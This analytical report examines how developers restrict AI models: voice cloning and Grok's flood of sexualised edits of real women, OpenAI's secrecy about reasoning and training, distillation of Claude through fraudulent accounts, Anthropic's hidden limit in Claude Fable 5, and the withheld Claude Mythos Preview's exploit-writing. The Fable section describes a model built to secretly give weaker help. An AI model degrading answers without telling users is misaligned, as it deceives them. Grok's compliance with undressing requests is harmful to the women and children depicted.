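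On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and suggested requiring payment details or identity documents, asking for proof of the right to use a voice, or checking every request by hand. It decided to limit voice cloning to subscribers, who paid from $5 a month, saying that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all of the malicious clips. If so, the measure was aimed at the right people, but the company did not publish figures showing how many of them then subscribed.

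A five-dollar fee does not stop someone who is determined to misuse a voice cloning tool. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording for a political consultant told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account, but only after the calls had gone out. In 2025, Consumer Reports assessed six voice cloning products and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed and only required users to tick a box.

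### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. It has an account on X, and users can give it instructions in a public reply. In December 2025, xAI let it edit photographs, free up to a daily limit. With a single reply to a woman's photograph, a man could now have Grok post an edited version beneath it showing her in her underwear. As Fontana and colleagues explain, someone making such an image previously needed a suitable tool, a photograph, a private place to generate the image and a separate place to publish it.

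Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. That implies about three million in all, including more than 23,000 of children. The group's definition included anyone in swimwear, and it could not tell from the images alone who had consented.

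But many people almost certainly had not. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the messages to Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. Plain requests worked, so users didn't have to trick the system.

France opened an investigation on 2 January 2026. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and it later began a formal investigation. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) still listed the case as open in October. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

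X imposed two restrictions in that time. On 9 January, it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot, the presumed reasoning was that people would behave if X had their names and card details. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Both measures had large gaps. When the paywall appeared, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still made images for free. After the second restriction, the app and website still produced sexual content in private. On X, Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)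 reported that such images were still on the service.

Critics also objected to the paywall itself. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described it as an attempt to make money from sexual abuse imagery, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". As a criticism of the choice of barrier, this is fair. A fee makes sense for a function that most people use innocently, such as photo editing. It is a strange response to requests to undress strangers, which X could have refused from everyone, as it said it was doing five days later. Charging for the tool could still have reduced the number of victims, whatever X hoped to earn from it.

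### Did the friction reduce abuse?

Restricting image generation to paying users probably reduced abuse on X. Before the paywall, verified users (roughly, those who pay) made 22% of the images in data collected by AI Forensics. Afterwards, they made virtually all of them. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the number of images by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to less than 10% by 13–14 January. Under the same assumptions, the two changes together would have cut the number of such images by more than 95%.

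That figure is rough because it assumes that paying users made as many images as before. The craze may also have been fading on its own. Conger and colleagues confirm that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but do not say by how much. No one can separate the paywall's effect from that of the filters, because the share of revealing images had already fallen before X announced its second restriction.

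To measure what was left, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In 50,041 of them, they could still examine an image Grok had made. In 1,526 of those 50,041, or about 3%, the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a person and Grok had complied. This 3% can't be compared with AI Forensics' earlier figure of half, because AI Forensics counted everyone who was lightly dressed, whether or not a user had asked for that.

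Only 5% of the abusive conversations involved swapping clothes for swimwear, which X had promised to block. More than half involved some other sexualised outfit, such as a latex suit or a maid's costume. Users often proceeded by small edits, such as opening a button or making a fabric transparent. A filter that only looks for forbidden words will miss many of these edits, so the filter has to compare the original photograph with the result.

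The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, presumably all paying subscribers. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, and the 170 responsible for more than one case accounted for 56%. X had these users' payment details, so being identifiable had evidently not deterred them, but it should have made them easy to ban. Among those who remained despite the fee, banning a few of the heaviest users might have prevented more abuse than the fee did.

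Whether people move elsewhere is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from the closure of a website rather than a restriction on a model. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography, shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums after these events. To estimate what would have happened without them, they built a comparison from the combined activity of other pornographic sections on the same forums.

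Deepfake activity rose after a major site closed. One forum had about 737 more posts a week than expected from its comparison, and another had 103 more in its section for AI-generated images. A 4chan board had roughly 3,300 more, and 86% of a sample of its opening posts asked for fake sexual images. Some of the growth on the first forum began before the law passed, and 4chan had just recovered from an outage. Still, none of the forums showed the sustained fall one would expect if the closure had discouraged the site's users.

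These people had sought out a forum for the purpose, whereas many of the people prompting Grok had just been scrolling through X. Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than three years when Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days, so many of the new requests probably came from people who had not already been making such pictures at home. Some were jokes or pictures of consenting people, but the rise suggests that convenience and an audience create abuse that would not otherwise happen. Friction should therefore work much better on casual users than on committed harassers, and it may do very little for a woman whose former partner is determined to humiliate her.

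### Punishing the act instead

Governments can punish abuse without restricting access to the model. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. On 20 May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. By September, the FTC had published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains how victims can complain about platforms that missed the deadline. The Justice Department has also seized websites, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* describes.

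The forum study can't show whether the duty to remove images works, because its data end in September 2025, before the duty began. An earlier audit of X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, gives some reason to think legal pressure matters. When researchers reported test images as non-consensual nudity, X removed none of them within three weeks, but it promptly removed those reported as copyright breaches. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

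Rules about distribution don't cover a picture that someone makes and keeps, and a victim may have to find an image before she can have it removed. Minnesota therefore regulated the tools. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A judge refused to block the law in September, but on 2 October an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban was in force for two months, which is too short to judge its effect. Even if the courts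 uphold the law, it may not cover much of what Grok made, because a picture of a woman in a bunny suit may not show an intimate body part.

The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* favours banning the creation of non-consensual sexual images with any tool, since Photoshop can also produce them, though with more effort. This is a sensible way to decide who is guilty, but the extra effort keeps most people from making such images, so even with a ban there would be reason to restrict the tools that make it easy.

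Punishing abusers also requires identifying them, which is easier when the model runs on a company's servers. xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to make sexual images. It could hardly do this if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### What legitimate users lose

Every barrier also stops people who mean no harm. In the sample from early 2026, about 97% of Grok's image conversations did not produce the abuse the researchers were looking for, yet the paywall applied to all of them. A filter that recognised sexualised edits of real people would have affected far fewer users.

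Satirists would lose the most from filters on names and faces. Politicians made up 5% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified. Donald Trump was one of the most frequent, and one user asked for an image of him in a gothic bunny costume. An automatic exception for satire of public figures, which some people would want for requests like this, would probably expose some private people and still block some legitimate jokes. The researchers' own model was right only 52% of the time when it sorted targets into groups such as politicians, online creators and private individuals. Searching the web, which the model could not do, would have helped, but the human reviewers often disagreed as well.

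Large fines could make developers even more cautious. Companies risk a $500,000 fine for each violation of Minnesota's ban on nudifying apps, so they have good reason to refuse requests for nude art or medical illustrations that come close to what it prohibits. Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, condemns the apps but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

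Researchers need to make or examine abusive images to find out whether a filter works, and a company that controls access can refuse them. X denied Fontana's team data requested under EU law, so the team used ten accounts created for the study, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Stricter identity checks would make such unapproved testing harder unless the law guaranteed researchers access.

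Some people have good reasons not to give their names. A dissident making cartoons of a dictator, or a woman hiding from a violent husband, may not trust a company to protect a copy of her passport, and hackers steal such records. Requiring payment also excludes people without bank cards. Consent checks can fail the people who most need a synthetic voice, because someone who has already lost the ability to speak cannot read out the test sentence.

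A developer can reduce these costs by restricting only the function that abusers need. ElevenLabs charged for cloning a voice but kept its ready-made voices free. X, by contrast, charged for every picture made through the Grok account, including pictures without people in them.

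## When is commercial advantage the reason?

A fee for using a model can deter abusers and also earn the developer money, so outsiders often cannot tell from the restriction alone which the developer wanted. Developers sometimes state their reasons, though. Since 2020, OpenAI has several times given a commercial reason for withholding something, usually alongside a safety reason.

### OpenAI's changing explanations

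In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights, as it had eventually done with GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could afford the API. And hosting the models would let OpenAI respond to misuse.

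The point about small businesses is a reason to offer an API, but not to keep the weights closed, because OpenAI could have offered an API and released the weights too. The other two reasons do require closed weights. If OpenAI had released them, other companies could have sold access to the same model, and OpenAI could not have shut anyone out. As an example of shutting users out, OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that, with Microsoft's help, it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

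When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI intended to license its technology. It wrote that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in TechTalks). A year later, it had changed its plan and had a product to sell.

With GPT-4, OpenAI also began to withhold knowledge. It sold access to the model, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, and that many others wanted to make the same thing. His ranking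 is good evidence of motive, because a company trying to pass off a commercial decision as a safety measure would have ranked safety first.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was also worried about copyright lawsuits. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that the company kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material.

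The secrecy also created a safety problem. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, for example. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons but that individual companies should not be making such decisions.

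Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. In an email that UPI (2024) dates to 2 January 2016, weeks after the company's founding, he had already told Elon Musk and others that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power to build an unsafe system. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so he was not protecting its sales.

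In the same email, Sutskever gave a self-interested reason for openness. He wrote in parentheses that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in VentureBeat). OpenAI released the email in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit by Musk, but the accompanying post (OpenAI, 2024) ended its quotation just before that remark.

In September 2024, OpenAI launched o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating someone. Monitoring works only if the developer has not trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without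 that training. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop.

OpenAI's next open release suggests that monitoring alone doesn't explain why it hid o1's reasoning. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning anyone running them can read in full. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it had again avoided training that reasoning to look acceptable, and it advised developers not to show it to their users. It could have offered o1's reasoning to paying developers on the same terms. Competition is the more likely reason it didn't, although OpenAI may have become less cautious in the intervening year.

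These were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sutskever had predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about it (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the API, such as a financial firm that keeps its customers' data on its own computers. Commercial interest can therefore also favour publishing. OpenAI had listed brand, recruitment and the attention of outside developers among the reasons companies publish weights.

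Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be better at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's list of open-weight models included only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for sorting content according to a written policy. The company offers its strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, only as a service.

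### Recovering the cost of training

Training a model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and expects to sell 500 million units of use, where a unit is a fixed amount of text. It needs a margin of $2 a unit to recover the training cost. If running the model costs $1 a unit, the company must charge at least $3.

If the company publishes the weights, a rival can host the same model with no training cost to recover and make a profit at $1.20 a unit. If the company matches that price, it earns 20 cents a unit, or $100 million, and loses $900 million on the model. If it keeps charging $3 and half its customers leave, it still loses $500 million. A company that foresees this will either keep the weights private or decide not to train the model, unless it can make its money some other way.

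Real margins seem to differ in the direction the example suggests. In *Kimi* (2026), the venture capital firm Wing VC estimates that closed developers keep more than 80% of their API revenue after running costs, while companies that host open models keep about 40–45%. These figures are unaudited. At those margins, if a unit costs $1 to run, the closed developer would charge more than $5 for it and the host about $1.70 to $1.80.

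The argument supports withholding the weights only until the company has recovered its costs. If it sold 400 million units in the first year at a margin of $2.50 each, it would recover its $1 billion and could then publish them. It might still refuse because a free copy of the old model would compete with its next one, but it could no longer give the cost of training the first model as its reason.

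Closed weights also can't protect the margin once someone else publishes an equally good model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the company in the example sold its 500 million units evenly over two years, it would sell about 83 million in four months. To recover the $1 billion before an equally good open model arrived, it would need a margin of $12 a unit instead of $2. Many customers would stay after that for convenience or reliability, but the company couldn't charge them as much.

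Some developers gain more from publishing their models' weights than they lose. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights within days. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers, and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. Releasing the weights would let other firms host the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese developers originally published weights for the practical purpose of winning users, attention and feedback. A company with plenty of computers and loyal customers has much less need to publish.

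### Does the revenue pay for safety?

OpenAI said in 2020 that its income would help pay for safety, among other things. It did need income. According to OpenAI's 2024 post about Musk, he gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, but by 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars a year. Donations of that size could not have kept a company at the frontier, and safety researchers who want to study the strongest models need someone to build them.

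But the same revenue pays for making models more capable. Suppose a company spends 5 cents of each dollar on safety and 50 cents on its next model. An extra $1 billion of revenue then pays for $50 million of safety research and $500 million of work on a more capable model, which makes the safety research more urgent. That could still be worthwhile if a less careful company would have made the same progress anyway. OpenAI's explanation didn't give the share of revenue that goes to each, and without those figures outsiders can't judge how much of a customer's payment goes to safety.

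Lambert accepts that open models reduce closed developers' profits. These developers then have less to reinvest, investors value them less, and the most powerful models arrive later. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had joined OpenAI by then, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. Lambert agrees and thinks the slowdown is good for society because it leaves more time to deal with new capabilities and gives any one company less power.

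Open models also spread whatever dangerous capabilities they have, and Lambert does not dismiss this risk. He wants the strongest models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. His position therefore supports a temporary lead for closed developers, but does not entitle them to the profits of a permanent one.

### What customers lose

Customers pay the profit margin on closed models. In Mozilla's comparison, an open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a widely used index of capability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses can use cheap open models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and save the expensive closed ones for their hardest problems. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

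Closed developers also compete with one another. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of its flagship. The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe* (2026) describes the launch as an escalation in a price war. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Closed weights evidently didn't stop prices from falling, although open models may have caused much of the fall. Open models don't always get cheaper, either. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. But if a model's weights are public, a customer who dislikes the developer's new price can look for another host.

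A firm with its own copy of a model can keep using a version that works. A customer that has built its products around a closed service has to accept the supplier's price rises, new rules and changes to the model's behaviour, or rebuild. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

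A firm with its own copy of an open model also has to run it. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that the most capable version of K3 needs several million dollars' worth of chips. In a survey of developers, Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and blamed poor deployment tools. A small firm without engineers may therefore depend on a host instead of the developer, though it can at least choose among hosts.

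### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a closed model, a rival sends it thousands or millions of prompts, such as programming problems, and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation works better if the answers include the reasoning, which is why hiding o1's reasoning had commercial value. The rival still has to build and train its own model, but it can skip some of the costly experiments that produced the original's skills.

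Developers use contracts to stop customers from using their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this for Claude, and Meta's LLaMA 2 licence had a similar rule. Such a contract can deter a company that fears a lawsuit or needs its account, but it does little to stop a foreign company using false names. It also does more than protect the developer's own work, because it can stop a customer from using Claude to help write code for a rival model that isn't trained on Claude's answers. Suppliers of ordinary tools seldom forbid their customers to compete with them.

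In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude's coding and reasoning skills. It alleged that they used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). In April, the White House described such campaigns as industrial-scale theft.

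The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough for each to pass as a busy programmer's. Distillation probably worries a company with a large training bill because it costs so much less. Even at a dollar each, 16 million exchanges would have cost $16 million, compared with the $1 billion in the earlier example.

Anthropic made the accusation and holds the account records, so outsiders depend heavily on its interpretation. The false accounts by themselves are weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, and The Next Web describes a grey market in which resellers offer access for as little as a tenth of the list price. Some of their customers presumably just want help with their code. To show distillation, Anthropic would need evidence from the prompts, such as thousands of accounts working through the same systematic set of problems.

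A count of exchanges also does not show how much they improved the accused companies' models. Lambert, who has visited Moonshot and knows how such models are built, argues that distillation from American models made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3. K3 came third on one general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot credited new design and training methods with about a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over its previous model. But the efficiency figure is Moonshot's own, and Lambert notes that a model trained by distillation can outperform its teacher, so K3's quality does not show how Moonshot made it. Moonshot could be very good at building models and still have copied a great deal. K3 also appeared five months after the accusation, which concerned earlier conduct.

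Critics also accuse Anthropic of protectionism because it trained Claude on copyrighted text collected from the web before it objected to others copying Claude. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't solve the economic problem. A separate safety argument against distillation is that a rival could copy a model's skills without its refusals, which would matter just as much if the copied company made no profit.

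### The limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit on requests about frontier model development. Fable would deliberately give weaker help with these requests without telling the user. Anthropic gave both a safety reason and a competitive reason for the limit, which it disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card at length.

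Anthropic's safety reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. If each model helps build a better one, progress could outpace efforts to keep it safe. Its examples of restricted work were pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. The competitive reason was that Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that building the rule into the model would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". A contract alone puts companies that obey it at a disadvantage to those that don't.

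Anthropic listed three methods it could use: changing the prompt before the model answered, adding a signal to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction (a steering vector), or using a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. Unlike these methods, Fable's filters for hacking, biology and distillation were visible to the user.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still restrict those organisations heavily. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average number of requests, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. Large AI laboratories probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller.

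Researchers objected within hours, many of them to the secrecy. Goldman quotes Lambert calling the policy "anti-science" and saying that Anthropic would take away his access to the best models in an underhand way. Users who get a bad answer from an openly restricted model can go elsewhere, but if the limit is hidden, a researcher might spend days on a flawed design or blame the limit for an ordinary mistake. According to The Next Web, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable was giving worse help with running models efficiently on graphics chips. Outsiders had no simple way to check whether the limit was responsible, or whether it affected only 0.03% of traffic.

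Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Howard, the critic of licensing, objected on safety grounds. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic's examples did not include such projects, but if a hidden filter misclassified one, the researchers would not know.

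Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. It said it had hidden the limit so it could launch quickly. People can probe a visible filter to find out what gets past it, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden filter could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Flagged requests would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, as they did with the other filters, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the filters.

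The restriction stayed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the disclosure but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. This would serve either purpose of the restriction equally well.

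### If only one reason had shaped the limit

If Anthropic had worried only about models speeding up their own development, it would not have mattered whether a customer was a competitor, except as a clue to how carefully they would use the help. Anthropic could have given access to vetted AI researchers from universities and even rival companies, much as it planned to give selected biologists a model without the biology filters. It would also have needed an equivalent limit on its own staff, who are among the people best placed to use Fable's help to build a stronger model.

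A limit designed only to hold back competitors would have exempted no rival, however careful, and would not have applied to Anthropic's own researchers. It would probably have covered a wider range of work, because a cheap chatbot or programming assistant can take Anthropic's customers even if it is far from the frontier. Restricting help with chip design might have been less of a priority, since most chip designers don't sell language models.

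The actual limit partly fit both the safety reason and the competitive one. It concentrated on frontier development, including chips, which fits the safety reason better. But it left Anthropic's own staff free to do such research, which fits the competitive reason better unless Anthropic could show that it supervised that research much better than its rivals did. In November 2026 Anthropic took a step towards restricting itself for safety too, by imposing a 14-day wait on its own researchers. This came five months after the limit on its customers, for which Anthropic had set no end date.

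The secrecy is poor evidence for either motive. A hidden limit would slow both a dangerous project and a commercial rival, because neither would know to switch to another model. Yet Anthropic had used visible filters for biology, where it feared mass deaths, and for distillation, where its commercial interest was most obvious. Its explanation that it wanted to launch before it had built a robust visible filter fits this pattern better. Wanting to launch quickly is also a commercial reason, but it has more to do with selling Fable than with holding back anyone else's model.

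## Was withholding Claude Mythos Preview justified?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was general-purpose, but in testing it had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. The company therefore offered Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a new programme for securing important software.

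The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

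This safety justification is easier for outsiders to check than most. A government institute tested the model, other companies tried cheaper models on the same flaws, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

### The argument for a head start

Most large programs contain security flaws that nobody has noticed. The people who maintain a program can remove a flaw with a patch, but if a criminal finds it first, he can write an exploit that uses it to crash a machine, steal data or take control. A model that is good at this work helps both maintainers and criminals, so it matters who gets it first.

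In Anthropic's technical account of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare such models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of securing open-source software. The danger is greatest during the transition, when attackers may put the new tools to use faster than software makers can. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first so that they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

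Withholding Mythos Preview gains time for defenders only if the model can do something that people can't already do with other tools. Otherwise, releasing it adds no risk. Defenders also have to fix the security flaws, and users have to install the fixes, before attackers get a comparable model, because they can exploit even a known flaw until it is patched.

### How good was the model?

Anthropic's most striking result came from asking its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6, its next-best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the exercise tested whether the model could build an attack, not whether it could find a new weakness.

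The team also ran the models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points. They graded the worst crash each model could cause from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Even a rate as low as ten successes in 7,000 attempts can be useful to an attacker, who can automate the attempts and may need only one success.

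The team looked for unknown flaws by giving the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, where it could read the code, run the program and test for flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to produce exploits overnight and had working ones by morning. If that is typical, the model increases the number of people who could carry out an attack.

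Anthropic stood to gain from impressive results, and outsiders could not check most of them. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some of the documents describing the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches its fingerprint. The fingerprints stop the company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but they do not show that the flaws are serious.

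Outsiders could check some of the claims from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD flaw through public records and found a fix dated 25 March in code that was otherwise about 27 years old.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

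The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better, completing the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation that no earlier model had completed in three of ten.

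### Ten thousand flaws and few patches

On 22 May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

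The 10,000 is a total of the partners' own counts, and Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. It gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, found 493 to be real but less serious, and rejected 165. More than 90% of the reviewed reports described real flaws, but the model had overrated the severity of more than a quarter. Anthropic had published a more flattering result in April, with reviewers agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

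Finding flaws was only useful if someone fixed them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs Anthropic had reported (14%). Anthropic pointed out that maintainers usually have 90 days before details become public, and that its count probably missed some patches. But it conceded that it was adding to the load on an already overloaded system. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked the company to slow down.

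Announcing a patch can even create a short-term danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In later testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone who had not installed the update would have been exposed.

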